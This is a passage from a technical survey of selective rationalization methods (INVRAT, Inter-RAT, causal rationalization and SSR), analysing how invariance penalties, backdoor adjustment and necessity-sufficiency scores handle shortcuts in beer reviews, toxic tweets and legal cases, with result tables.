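| Model | All tweets, F1 | Neutral minority mentions | Offensive minority terms | Other swear words | African American English |
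|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 91.7 | 90.1 / 8.4 | 98.6 / 81.0 | 97.0 / 63.4 | 95.9 / 16.9 |
| Classifier with all listed words deleted | 90.9 | 86.0 / 18.3 | 98.1 / 78.6 | 96.4 / 61.7 | 95.1 / 18.7 |
| INVRAT, lexical | 91.0 | 85.5 / 3.4 | 97.5 / 76.2 | 97.2 / 61.1 | 95.0 / 19.6 |
| INVRAT, dialect | 91.0 | 85.9 / 3.4 | 97.6 / 71.4 | 97.1 / 57.9 | 93.1 / 14.0 |

The clearest gain is on neutral mentions of minorities, where the false positive rate fell by more than half. But F1 on the same tweets fell by over four points, because INVRAT also missed more of the toxic ones. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such tweets and to labelling problems. The false positive rates for offensive minority terms are all averages of multiples of 1/14, so they seem to be based on about 14 non-toxic tweets. The drop from 81.0% to 71.4% would then be between one and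 two tweets per run.

For other swear words, INVRAT still flagged well over half of the harmless tweets. Zhou and colleagues had reduced that rate much further, from 64.7% to 43.7%, by training a larger classifier alongside a second one given only swear-word counts. This lowered F1 on all tweets from 92.3% to 85.6%. On African American English, they reached a rate of 13.7%, about the same as INVRAT's dialect version, by training only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for the classifier.

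The cause of INVRAT's gains is uncertain for two reasons. For each INVRAT model, Chuang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest false positive rate on validation data among those whose F1 was within 3% of the best. They describe this rule only for INVRAT, so part of its advantage over the ordinary classifier may come from checkpoint selection. They also did not test a selector and predictor trained without the invariance penalty, so their results don't show how much the penalty contributes.

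### Does the label depend on its cause in the same way everywhere?

Lin and colleagues turn the assumption that P(Y|cause) is the same in every environment into a rule for choosing environments. The rule requires the label to be independent of the environment given the cause. They prove that it can fail when environments are assigned as a function of the label, or of the text and the label together.

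The beer split uses the target rating, so it is open to this problem. The beer model from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* shows how. In that model the smell comments agree with the smell label in 90% of reviews, and the taste comments agree with it in 75.6%. Put the reviews in which the taste comments agree with the smell label into one environment, and the rest into another. How often the comments agree with the label then depends on the environment:

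| Comments | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Smell (the cause) | 97.6% | 66.4% |
| Taste (the shortcut) | 100% | 0% |

The smell comments are no longer invariant, because a label that contradicts them usually contradicts the taste comments too, which puts the review in the second environment. INVRAT's penalty, before weighting by λ, is 0.12 bits for the smell comments and 0.80 bits for the taste comments. It still favors the smell comments, which are the right passage, but it penalizes them even though they cause the label. The example exaggerates the effect, because Chang and colleagues drew both environments from the half of the reviews with smaller errors.

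Dividing by brand would avoid the problem unless reviewers score famous brands more generously for the same smell. Lin and colleagues encountered a similar case when classifying land cover from satellite data and testing on Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with environments derived from location and 62.5% with environments derived from climate. They attribute the difference to the climate variables carrying information about the land cover itself.

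The tweets' labels may be unreliable, since the annotators saw each tweet out of context and Zhou and colleagues found many annotation errors. If annotators are quicker to call a phrase toxic when it is in African American English, the relation between the phrase's meaning and its label varies by dialect, and an invariance penalty then counts against the genuine evidence. Zhou and colleagues got better results by correcting the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets into white-aligned English, and relabelled a tweet labelled toxic as harmless if a classifier rated its translation harmless.

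### Do the environments vary every shortcut?

Lin and colleagues prove that it is also necessary for each shortcut's relation to the label to change under some available division of the data. A shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment improves accuracy without incurring a penalty, so the optimum includes it. This fits the toxic-language results, in which dividing tweets by vocabulary did not reduce the bias against African American English, and the false positive rate for tweets in that dialect rose from 16.9% to 19.6%.

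The lexical division has a further weakness, which follows from the definition of the penalty. The environment depends only on which listed words a tweet contains. If the selector always keeps those words, the rationale reveals the environment, so

H(Y|Z, E) = H(Y|Z)

and the penalty is zero. Leaving the words out can be costly, because an ordinary word such as "you" is more likely to come from a toxic tweet in the swear-word environment than elsewhere. In theory, then, this division pushes the selector towards the words it is meant to avoid. In the experiment, the lexical version did no better than the dialect version on any of the three word lists, so its gains may have little to do with how it divides the tweets.

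Liu and colleagues object more generally that environment-based methods require prior knowledge of the shortcuts and address only the ones someone has listed. This objection applies more to the tweets than to the beer reviews, where the split requires the other ratings but no list of misleading phrases. Liu and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues as showing that removing all shortcuts by dividing a dataset is nearly impossible. The theorem is narrower than that, since it rules out only finding the causes from texts and labels alone, and the same paper proves that they can be found with suitable extra information.

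### Results on invariant risk minimization

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the strength of the relation varies by environment for d other features. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more than d environments.

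With fewer environments, the variation in one shortcut can cancel the variation in another. Suppose the palate passage indicates the smell label with strength 2 in one environment and 1 in the other, while the verdict has strengths 1 and 2. If both are equally noisy, their sum has strength 3 in both environments. A classifier that uses this sum satisfies the invariance condition exactly, and using the sum alongside the genuine feature lowers the training loss.

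This failure does not directly apply to INVRAT, which selects passages and cannot add them together. If INVRAT keeps both the palate passage and the verdict, the environment-aware predictor can rely more on the palate passage in one environment and more on the verdict in the other, which makes the penalty positive. The sum could avoid the penalty only if the selector encoded it in which words it selects.

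Rosenfeld and colleagues' second result, for non-linear models, does apply to a selector. They construct a model that uses only the genuine features on inputs close to the training data and all the features elsewhere. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as d grows, so it can hardly be distinguished from the right model during training. In environments far from the training data it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and when the shortcuts reverse it can get about 97.5% of the labels wrong. A selector reads the whole text, so it could likewise keep the smell passage in familiar reviews and the verdict in unfamiliar ones.

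In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reply that this construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Two sets of reviews from one website overlap heavily, so the danger is greater when a model moves to another source. They also prove that almost any two environments have the same invariant predictors as the whole family if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities vary analytically (a strong form of smoothness) with an underlying parameter.

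The practical version of IRM fared worse in their analysis. In a simplified form of the colored-digit test, the digit predicts the wrong label 10% of the time. The color predicts the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The test loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRM restricted to a linear final classifier, the idea behind IRMv1. Adding training environments doesn't help as long as the color predicts the wrong label less than 28% of the time in each.

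INVRAT avoids that failure because it uses full networks as predictors, but it is exposed to another that Kamath and colleagues describe, in which training has to select between two invariant features. In their example, one feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other has a lower loss in the training environments but a loss of up to 0.50 elsewhere, so IRM selects it even though its worst-case loss is higher.

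### Inferring the environments

When no environment labels exist, an algorithm can try to infer them. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) first trains an ordinary classifier, then looks for the division of the data that makes this classifier look least invariant. This works if the classifier relies on the shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets. It reached 67.2% test accuracy on the one where the digit's shape is the cause, as good as IRM with the true environments. On the one where color is the cause, it reached 17.8%, against 84.7% for IRM, because it again treated shape as invariant.

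The paper's own method, ZIN, learns the division from an auxiliary variable that meets the two conditions above, such as the year a house was built when the task is to predict prices. Its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of this information. In a smile-recognition task where smiling correlated with gender, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test case was 47.6% with one annotated attribute and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender. For beer reviews, the date or the brewery might serve as the auxiliary variable.

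*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Yong and colleagues, 2023) drops the auxiliary variable and divides the data by attributes that are independent of the target. The method still relies on assumptions about the data, which the impossibility theorem shows are necessary.

Four papers from 2025 continue this work on other kinds of data. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* clusters the features its model judges unstable and treats each cluster as an environment. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* assigns trajectories to environments to minimize the overall loss, even when the number of environments is unknown. *TIF*, on Android malware, repeats the requirement that a division into environments must expose the unstable information. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* is motivated by the invariance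 assumption but proves guarantees that do not depend on it. Another approach in selective rationalization is backdoor adjustment, a causal correction that does not need environments.

### Noise satisfies the constraint

Even ideal environments leave a gap in the criterion. Suppose every environment has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, as in the beer experiment, and the selector keeps words that have nothing to do with the label. The label is then a coin toss given the rationale, and it remains one when the environment is known too:

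H(Y|Z) = H(Y|Z, E) = 1 bit

The penalty is zero for pure noise, so noise counts as perfectly invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a feature extractor that outputs nothing also technically counts as invariant in IRM.

Only the accuracy term penalizes such a rationale, and the invariance penalty can outweigh it when λ is large. When the environments are divided by taste comments, as described above, selecting the smell comments gives a loss of 0.469 + 0.122λ bits, while selecting noise gives a loss of 1 bit for any λ. Once λ exceeds about 4.4, the selector gets a lower loss by keeping noise than by keeping the cause.

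Sampling error can have the same effect, because in a finite dataset even the true cause is never exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the linear form of IRM finds the right predictor, and shifted the error rates by at most half a percentage point. After the shift, linear IRM with its constraint enforced exactly learned to output zero for every input. Lin and colleagues accordingly prove their guarantee for ZIN only for λ below a limit that falls as the predictors' errors grow.

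### So does a code for the label

The accuracy term removes noise, but it does not remove a code that is equally reliable in every environment. For example, the selector could read the smell passage and keep only a hyphen when the passage is unfavorable and only the word "the" when it is favorable. This code has the same loss as the passage itself, 0.469 bits, and is only one token long.

A code can even achieve a lower loss than the correct rationale. In the three-passage example used to motivate INVRAT, the smell passage and the verdict together satisfy the constraint and leave only 0.258 bits of uncertainty. A word budget might prevent the selector from keeping both passages, but the selector can still read both and use four different filler words to signal the four combinations. This code gives the lower loss at any λ.

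The code can have a lower loss than the smell passage even if its reliability varies between environments. If it is right 95% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, with balanced labels, the penalty is only 0.0066 bits. With λ = 10, the total loss is about 0.45 bits, compared with 0.469 for the smell passage. The proof by Lin and colleagues, like the worst-case theorem for INVRAT, does not cover codes, because it compares only fixed sets of features.

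In the toxic-language study, the selector comes close to encoding the label in the rationale. Chuang and colleagues report that it tends to keep no words from tweets that are easy to recognize as harmless, such as "A shark washed up in the street after a cyclone in Australia", and the predictor then labels the empty rationale non-toxic. They suggest that the selector drops these words because their predictive power is unstable. An empty rationale makes some sense for a harmless tweet, which has no toxic words to select, but the predictor is right only because the selector has already classified the full tweet as harmless.

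## Causal interventions on the rationale

Unlike INVRAT, two methods from 2023 use a single dataset without environment labels. They rely on another idea from causal inference, the intervention, in which a variable is set to a chosen value instead of just observed. Interventional Rationalization (Inter-RAT) is designed to cancel the influence of a hidden common cause on the selector and the predictor. Causal Rationalization (CR) removes selected words one at a time and rewards selections in which each removal makes the prediction worse.

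### Confounders and backdoor adjustment

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In the beer model from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, the confounder is the brand:

taste comments ← brand → smell comments → smell label

Statisticians call this a backdoor path because it starts at the taste comments with an arrow pointing into them. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) uses the same graph for spurious text in general, with an unobservable common cause.

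The notation P(Y | do(T = t)) stands for the probability of Y if someone set T to t, overriding whatever normally determines it. It can differ from P(Y | T = t), the probability among cases in which T took that value by itself. Backdoor adjustment calculates the first quantity from ordinary data. It needs a variable B that blocks every backdoor path from T to Y and is not an effect of T. The formula, given for example in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), is

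P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_b P(Y | T = t, B = b) P(B = b)

The ordinary conditional probability is an average of the same terms with different weights, P(B = b | T = t) in place of P(B = b). With the numbers of the beer model, the terms for a favorable taste comment are:

| Brand | Share of all reviews | Share of reviews with favorable taste comments | Positive smell labels among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
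| Good | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Bad | 50% | 10% | 18% |

Weighting by the third column reproduces the 75.6% that makes taste comments a shortcut. Weighting by the second column gives 50%, the same as guessing, because taste comments have no effect on the smell label. When smell comments are favorable, the label is positive 90% of the time whatever the brand, so the adjustment doesn't change that figure. Anyone who knew the brand of each beer could therefore tell the cause from the shortcut.

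*Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that the method handles observed confounders. Adjusting for an imperfect substitute for a confounder corrects surprisingly little. For example, if the dataset contains only a guess at the brand that is right 80% of the time, adjusting for the guess lowers the figure for taste comments from 75.6% to 71.3%, when the correct figure is 50%.

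### How Inter-RAT computes its adjustment

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from Chinese criminal cases in which a model has to predict the charge. In one, the defendant punched the victim, who fell, hit his head and later died. The correct charge is manslaughter. Intentional homicide is the more common charge, and descriptions of it also mention violence and death, so a model can do well by predicting it whenever such words appear and ignoring the words that show the death was due to negligence.

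In their causal graph, a confounder C, the "context prior", influences the text X, the rationale Z and the label Y. This opens two backdoor paths:

X ← C → Z
Z ← C → Y

The first path is supposed to explain why the selector keeps the wrong words. The second would not exist if the rationale contained only the genuine reason for the label, and Yue and colleagues attribute it to the sparsity level. If the target share of selected tokens is larger than the true rationale, the selector has to keep extra words. In their ten-token example, "He thinks this beer smells great and tastes terrific.", the target is smell and the true rationale is "smells great", but at a sparsity level of 50% the selector keeps "smells great and tastes terrific".

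Since nobody has recorded C, the labels take its place. Each of the N labels gets a vector c₁, …, c_N, so the beer reviews have two, one for positive and one for negative. For every word x_j the selector then goes through these steps:

1. It encodes the word as a vector f(x_j).
2. It compares this vector with each label vector, which gives similarity weights λ₁, …, λ_N that sum to one.
3. It multiplies each label vector by its similarity weight and by P(cᵢ), the share of training texts with that label, and adds up the results.
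4. It combines the sum with the word's own vector to get the probability of keeping the word:

P(m_j | do(X)) ≈ softmax(W₁ f(x_j) + W₂ Σᵢ λᵢ P(cᵢ) cᵢ)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The backdoor formula would average the probabilities computed under each label. Inter-RAT averages the scores first, which needs only one softmax but gives a somewhat different result. For example, if the score for keeping a word is 2 under a label with weight 0.75 and −2 under a label with weight 0.25, the average of the two probabilities is 69%, while the probability computed from the average score is 73%.

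The predictor makes the same calculation, using a vector for the whole rationale instead of the word vector. The selector then draws its mask from the adjusted probability P(m_j | do(X)), and the cross-entropy loss compares the true label with the predictor's adjusted output. The limits on length and continuity are the same as in RNP. Unlike INVRAT, Inter-RAT has no extra penalty and so no weight λ to tune.

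### Adjusting for something nobody observed

The labels are a poor choice for B in the backdoor formula. B cannot be an effect of the rationale, as the label is in the graph, and the label does not record the brand. Adjusting for the smell label would be useless. Given the label, the probability that it is positive is 1 or 0 whatever the rationale, so the formula returns the share of positive labels in the data. In the beer model that share is 50% for both the taste comments and the smell comments.

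Inter-RAT avoids this outcome because it never uses a review's own label in the adjustment. It compares every word and every rationale with the vectors of all the labels. But the predictor's adjusted output therefore depends on the rationale alone, as in RNP, and the loss is still the cross-entropy with the observed labels. For a rationale of favorable taste comments, a flexible predictor reaches its lowest loss by giving the positive label a probability of 75.6%, whereas a correct adjustment would give 50%. The lowest possible loss for any rationale is again H(Y|Z), so in theory Inter-RAT selects the same rationales as the MMI criterion, including shortcuts. It also does not penalize the selector for using a code such as the hyphen.

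The first backdoor path is also doubtful, because the selector's only inputs are the text and a random draw. It selects in the same way whether someone set the text or merely observed it, so P(Z | do(X)) equals P(Z | X). A skewed training set can bias its selections by shaping its parameters. But those parameters are the same for every review, so they can't make texts and rationales correlate across reviews as a confounder does.

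Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the confounder is hard to observe. They justify using the label set instead with an argument from earlier work, that the label set is a partially observed child of the confounder, meaning an effect that carries some information about it. The 80% guess at the brand is also such a child, and adjusting for it removed only about a sixth of the bias. In an appendix, they work through a case whose context prior has four parts, one for each of three charges and one for everything unobserved, but the implementation has vectors only for the labels.

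They test the adjustment itself in one experiment. Positive reviews greatly outnumber negative ones in their data on beer appearance, so they replaced the true label shares in the formula with equal ones. Token F1 fell, which they take as evidence that the prior distribution is critical for the backdoor adjustment. The experiment shows that the shares affect the network's performance, but not whether the label vectors capture any confounder, because changing the shares also changes the size of the terms that the network adds to each word. In their limitations section, they mention that the method has no label set to use when the target is a continuous rating, and they name instrumental variables, a technique for unobserved confounders, as a possible way forward.

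### Inter-RAT's results

For the main test, Yue and colleagues trained on the correlated beer reviews without balancing the labels. For appearance this gave 202,385 positive and 12,897 negative reviews. All models used recurrent networks and pretrained word vectors. Besides RNP and INVRAT, the comparison included DARE, an earlier method from the same group that uses the unselected words to guide the selection and makes no causal adjustment. The token F1 scores were:

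| Aspect | Sparsity level | RNP | INVRAT | DARE | Inter-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 23.6 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| Appearance | 20% | 42.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| Appearance | 30% | 30.5 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| Aroma | 10% | 37.6 | 40.1 | 47.5 | 51.1 |
| Aroma | 20% | 43.5 | 37.5 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| Aroma | 30% | 36.4 | 33.8 | 44.2 | 49.6 |
| Palate | 10% | 24.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
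| Palate | 20% | 27.8 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| Palate | 30% | 22.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.8 |

Inter-RAT has the best score in every row and leads RNP by up to 31 points. Much of that lead may have little to do with confounding, because DARE comes within 1.1 to 5.4 points of Inter-RAT without any adjustment.

A second experiment isolates the predictor's adjustment by comparing the full model with Inter-once, a variant that adjusts only the selector. On the palate aspect, the two classified about equally well at low sparsity levels. As the level rose towards 100%, the full model kept improving, while Inter-once gained slowly and sometimes got worse. This fits the idea that superfluous words bring shortcuts into the prediction. But the measure was classification F1 on reviews from the same source, where shortcuts help. Also, at 100% every word is selected, so the comparison there is between two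 ordinary classifiers.

On movie reviews with a sparsity level of 20%, token F1 was 35.7 for Inter-RAT, 28.3 for INVRAT and 34.9 for A2R, the method that Yu, Zhang and colleagues designed to counter interlocking. On 134,739 Chinese criminal cases, Inter-RAT predicted the charge with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for RNP and 89.9% for NeurJudge, a specialized legal model that does not produce rationales. Yue and colleagues observe that NeurJudge also adds label vectors to the text encoding, and that its formula is nearly the same as theirs without the factor P(cᵢ). They take this as a sign that NeurJudge approximates a causal intervention. It is equally plausible that label vectors help a classifier whether or not the causal interpretation is right.

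These cases have no annotated rationales, so three people with training in computer science and law rated the models' rationales for 100 of them from 1 to 5. Inter-RAT averaged 4.29 over usefulness, completeness and fluency, DARE 4.22, ChatGPT 4.14 and INVRAT 3.57. On usefulness alone, DARE scored slightly higher than Inter-RAT, at 4.57 against 4.52.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

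CR leaves confounders aside and intervenes on the selection. It builds on a quantity from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a cause and an outcome that are each either present or absent, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that setting the cause to 1 would make the outcome occur and setting it to 0 would prevent it, as *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) puts it:

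PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

Here Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes under the two settings. The probability is defined over both outcomes jointly, although only one of them happens in any one case.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, apply this to the mask M. The text stays fixed, the cause is the selection, and the outcome is that the label comes out as the correct value y. Comparing a selection with all its alternatives is impractical, since a rationale of 14 words has 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 other versions. They therefore define a conditional version for one word at a time, CPNS, which holds the rest of the selection fixed:

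CPNS_j = P(label is y with word j kept, and not y with word j dropped | X)

The score for a whole rationale is the geometric mean of its words' scores, so that long texts do not score lower just because they have more words. This score is a valid proxy for the PNS of the whole rationale only if the words don't interact, or if their interactions are uniform across the text.

Four cases are possible for a given word, and the middle two matter:

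| Label is y with the word | Label is y without it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a |
| Yes | No | b |
| No | Yes | c |
| No | No | d |

CPNS is b. Since nobody can see a text's label both with and without the word, no dataset reveals b directly. What one can estimate is how often the label is y with the word, a + b, and how often it is y without the word, a + c. The difference is b − c. Three assumptions connect this difference to b:

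- Consistency: the label observed under a selection is the label that setting this selection would have produced.
- Ignorability: given the text, the selection is independent of the labels that the different selections would produce. Zhang and colleagues explain this as the text containing all relevant information, with no unmeasured confounder.
- Monotonicity: dropping a selected word never turns a wrong label into the right one, so c = 0.

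With all three, CPNS equals the difference. Monotonicity often fails, especially early in training. Without it, b is still at least as large as b − c, and a probability is never negative, which leaves a lower bound:

CPNS_j ≥ max(0, P(y | word j kept) − P(y | word j dropped))

The predictor supplies both probabilities. It reads the rationale once as selected and once with word j removed.

### One flip, and the loss

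Take the negative aroma review from the hyphen example and suppose the selector has kept "stale cereal grains dominate". Suppose also that the predictor gives the negative label a probability of 0.92. The flips might then look like this:

| Word dropped | Probability of the negative label | Lower bound on CPNS |
|---|---|---|
| stale | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| cereal | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| grains | 0.91 | 0.01 |
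| dominate | 0.94 | 0 |

"Stale" is the word that the prediction depends on. Dropping "dominate" raises the probability slightly, so its bound is zero.

Zhang and colleagues add these values to the usual objective as a reward with weight μ:

min over selector and predictor of H_c(Y, Ŷ) + λ · sparsity penalty − μ · mean over j of log(CPNS_j + 1)

In the example, the mean of the logarithms is 0.086. With their setting of μ = 0.1, the reward lowers the loss by 0.0086, about a tenth of the cross-entropy (0.083).

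The 1 inside the logarithm prevents an infinite loss when a bound is zero. The choice of constant also changes what the term rewards, although Zhang and colleagues write that it has no influence on the optimization. A true geometric mean is zero if any word is unnecessary, so "dominate" alone would reduce the rationale's score to zero. With a constant close to zero, the training signal would come mainly from the words with the lowest bounds. With 1, the logarithm is nearly linear over the relevant range, so the term behaves much like an ordinary average, in which one decisive word makes up for several unnecessary ones.

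Every flip requires another pass through the predictor, so during training they flip only a random sample of the selected words, equal in number to 5% of the words in the text. The beer reviews in their experiments average about 90 words, so each gets four or five flips. They still name the computation required for long texts as the method's main limitation and suggest flipping whole clauses or sentences instead.

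### Does a flip change the world or the model?

Zhang and colleagues justify the causal reading with an account of how labels arise. A person reads the text, marks the important passages, and then uses only those passages to decide on the label. In this account the mask is a cause of the label, so a different mask could have led to a different label. In their equations, the true selector and the true predictor represent this person's selection and decision.

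Training flips a different mask, which the model's selector chooses after the reviewer has scored the beer. The score is therefore the same whichever words the selector keeps. If Y in the definition of CPNS were the recorded score, removing a word would never change it, and CPNS would be zero for every word in every review. A positive CPNS therefore reflects how the predictor reacts to losing a word. It is a fair measure of how much the prediction relies on the word, but it doesn't establish whether the word is a reason for the label.

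In the beer model, CR can still expose a shortcut if the rationale also contains the cause and the shortcut adds nothing to it. If the selector keeps only favorable taste comments, a well-trained predictor gives the positive smell label a probability of 75.6%, against 50% with nothing selected. Removing the taste comments lowers the prediction by 25.6 points, although their true effect is zero. If the selector also keeps the smell comments, the prediction is 90% with or without the taste comments, so the bound for the taste comments is zero. Removing the smell comments instead lowers the prediction by 14.4 points.

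In a simulation from the CR paper, two correlated features determine the label, and a third is a noisy copy of the first. Using all three gives the same accuracy as using only the two that determine the label, but that pair has the highest average CPNS.

The overall verdict is a harder case, because the score influences it directly. In the three-passage example from the INVRAT paper, a favorable smell passage and a favorable verdict together make a positive score 98.8% likely, and each alone makes it 90% likely, so dropping either one lowers that probability by 8.8 points. With ideal predictors, CPNS must score the two passages equally, because it depends only on the joint distribution, which is symmetric between them.

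Codes score even higher than genuine evidence. If a hyphen stands for "negative", removing it might lower the probability of the negative label from 99% to 1%, and removing a phrase of genuine evidence would rarely cause so large a drop. Because the reward also trains the predictor, the score can rise without any change in the rationale if the predictor becomes more sensitive to single words. The term therefore does not protect against degeneration and may encourage it.

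The same argument appears in work on explanations written by language models. These rationales are generated rather than selected from the input, so there is no mask to flip. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace one step of a model's written reasoning, have a model rewrite the rest, and check whether the answer is still correct. On grade-school math problems, removing the steps that failed this necessity test cut the average from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%.

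Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, argue that one cannot tell from a correct answer whether the written reasoning produced it or only justified it afterwards, because both cases would look the same in the data. They transfer the reasoning to similar problems and keep it only if it yields correct answers there too. Their test is closer to INVRAT than to CR and shares INVRAT's weakness. A factor that acts equally on all the similar problems would pass, so they call the test necessary but not sufficient.

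### Redundant words

Reviewers repeat themselves, and CPNS gives a good reason almost no credit when another makes it unnecessary. Suppose a rationale contains "smells great" and "wonderful aroma", and the predictor gives the positive label a probability of 95%. Removing either phrase lowers this only to 94%, because the other remains, but removing both lowers it to 50%. The bound is therefore 0.01 for each phrase alone and 0.45 for the two together.

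This may be acceptable if the rationale should be as short as possible, since dropping one phrase restores the value of the other. It is a problem for token F1, which counts every word in the annotated sentences. It also pushes the selector towards text that the rest of the rationale doesn't repeat, and that text may be a shortcut. In the three-passage example, a verdict that errs independently of the smell passage scores higher than a second, equivalent phrase about smell would.

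In the CR paper, measured CPNS fell steadily on average as the selected share rose from 1% to 20%, so Zhang and colleagues advise comparing it only between rationales of the same length. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) finds a related limitation in the original quantities. Necessity and PNS depend on what would happen under a change, not on which causal path was active in the actual case, so they can be misleading about a cause whose influence something else had blocked.

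### CR's results

Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, for both selector and predictor, and kept reviews of up to 120 words. At test time every model selected the top 10% of words, with no continuity term. One baseline, VIB, uses the same sparsity penalty as CR and lacks only the CPNS term, which makes it the most informative comparison. FR is the method in which selector and predictor share an encoder. Token F1 on the reviews as written, averaged over five runs, was:

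| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| VIB | 26.8 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
| INVRAT | 26.7 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
| CR | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
| FR, original learning rate | 23.7 | 28.0 | 22.4 |
| FR, lower learning rate | 26.3 | 35.4 | 31.8 |

Compared with VIB, the CPNS term adds 8.9 points for aroma, 2.9 for palate and 1.2 for appearance. The appearance gain is about the size of the variation between runs, and each test set has only 200 reviews.

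The comparison with INVRAT is less informative. Each review in the public version of the data has a score for only one aspect, so Zhang and colleagues had to predict the missing scores from the text and form environments from these predictions. INVRAT depends on differences between environments, which errors in the predicted scores would reduce.

The table has two rows for FR because the first experiments trained it with a learning rate too high for good rationales. An appendix reports the new figures. The retuned FR has no causal term, yet it beats CR by 5.3 points on palate and comes within 3.6 points of it on aroma. On those two aspects, changing the learning rate moved FR's score by more than most of the differences between methods in the table.

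Adding the continuity term improved all methods. CR scored 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1 on the three aspects, ahead of the next best by 2.3, 7.9 and 2.9 points. On hotel location, CR scored 36.9 and VIB scored 35.3. CR also had the highest CPNS on the beer test data, as expected, since it was the only method trained to raise it. FR had the lowest CPNS, but in a test with planted punctuation it selected the planted marks less often than RNP and VIB did. A high CPNS therefore doesn't guarantee that a method avoids shortcuts.

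### Finding shortcuts with the help of annotators

Inter-RAT and CR both try to distinguish reasons from correlations using only texts and labels. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes SSR, which also uses human annotations of the correct rationale words for 25% of the training texts.

To find the shortcuts, they first train an ordinary selector and predictor without annotations and run it on the annotated texts. A word that this model selects but the annotators did not mark is a potential shortcut token, and three or more such words in a row count as a shortcut. In a negative movie review, this procedure found "received a lukewarm response on review sites". Other people's opinions predict the label, but they are not the reviewer's reason for disliking the film.

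The rule assumes that a model trained without annotations selects a mixture of true rationale and shortcuts. Some of the words it selects beyond the annotated rationale may be genuine evidence that the annotators missed, and training then teaches the predictor to ignore them. The minimum of three adjacent words excludes most degenerate rationales, such as a single hyphen, so the method addresses only spurious text.

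Yue and colleagues use the shortcuts in two ways. The first version gives the predictor a shortcut alone and penalizes any confident answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the predictor's output. With two classes, the penalty is 0.51 if the predictor assigns 90% probability to the negative class and zero if it assigns 50%. The same predictor handles annotated and unannotated texts, so what it learns about shortcuts carries over. The second version trains another network to generate the internal representation of a text's shortcut from the full text. The penalty can then also be applied to imitated shortcuts for texts without annotations.

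They tested both with BERT on five datasets from ERASER, a benchmark with human rationales. Movies consists of film reviews, MultiRC and BoolQ of reading comprehension, Evidence Inference of questions about medical trials, and FEVER of claims to verify. Token F1 was:

| Dataset | No annotations | Inter-RAT | 25% annotated | SSR, first version | SSR, second version | All annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
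| Movies | 28.1 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 38.2 |
| MultiRC | 23.9 | 30.7 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 59.4 |
| BoolQ | 19.7 | 21.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 8.9 | 9.9 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 31.3 | 16.5 |
| FEVER | 25.4 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 68.9 |

The fair baseline for SSR is the column with 25% annotated, which uses the same annotations without the shortcut terms. SSR beats it by 0.8 to 6.3 points. On most of the datasets, the annotations add far more than the shortcut terms do, with the largest gain, 31.5 points, on MultiRC. Inter-RAT, rerun here by its own group, is within about one point of the plain model on three of the five datasets.

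The authors also replaced the shortcuts in annotated texts with other words and left the labels unchanged. This procedure comes closer than any other in these papers to an intervention on the text itself, because it breaks the link between shortcut and label in the training data. Random replacements raised the second version's token F1 from 34.6 to 36.7 on Movies but lowered it from 57.0 to 44.3 on MultiRC.

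A test on a different source gives more direct evidence about shortcuts. After training on the Movies reviews, which are by ordinary viewers, the models classified SST-2, a set of terse reviews by professional critics. The F1 was 45.3 for the model without annotations, 75.9 for the semi-supervised baseline with 25% annotated, and 79.4 and 79.9 for the two versions of SSR. Replacing shortcuts with words of similar meaning raised the SSR scores to 82.4 and 83.5. On IMDB reviews, which resemble the training data, the semi-supervised baseline and both versions of SSR scored about 90, within a point of one another.

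## Matching the rationale to the full input in features and outputs

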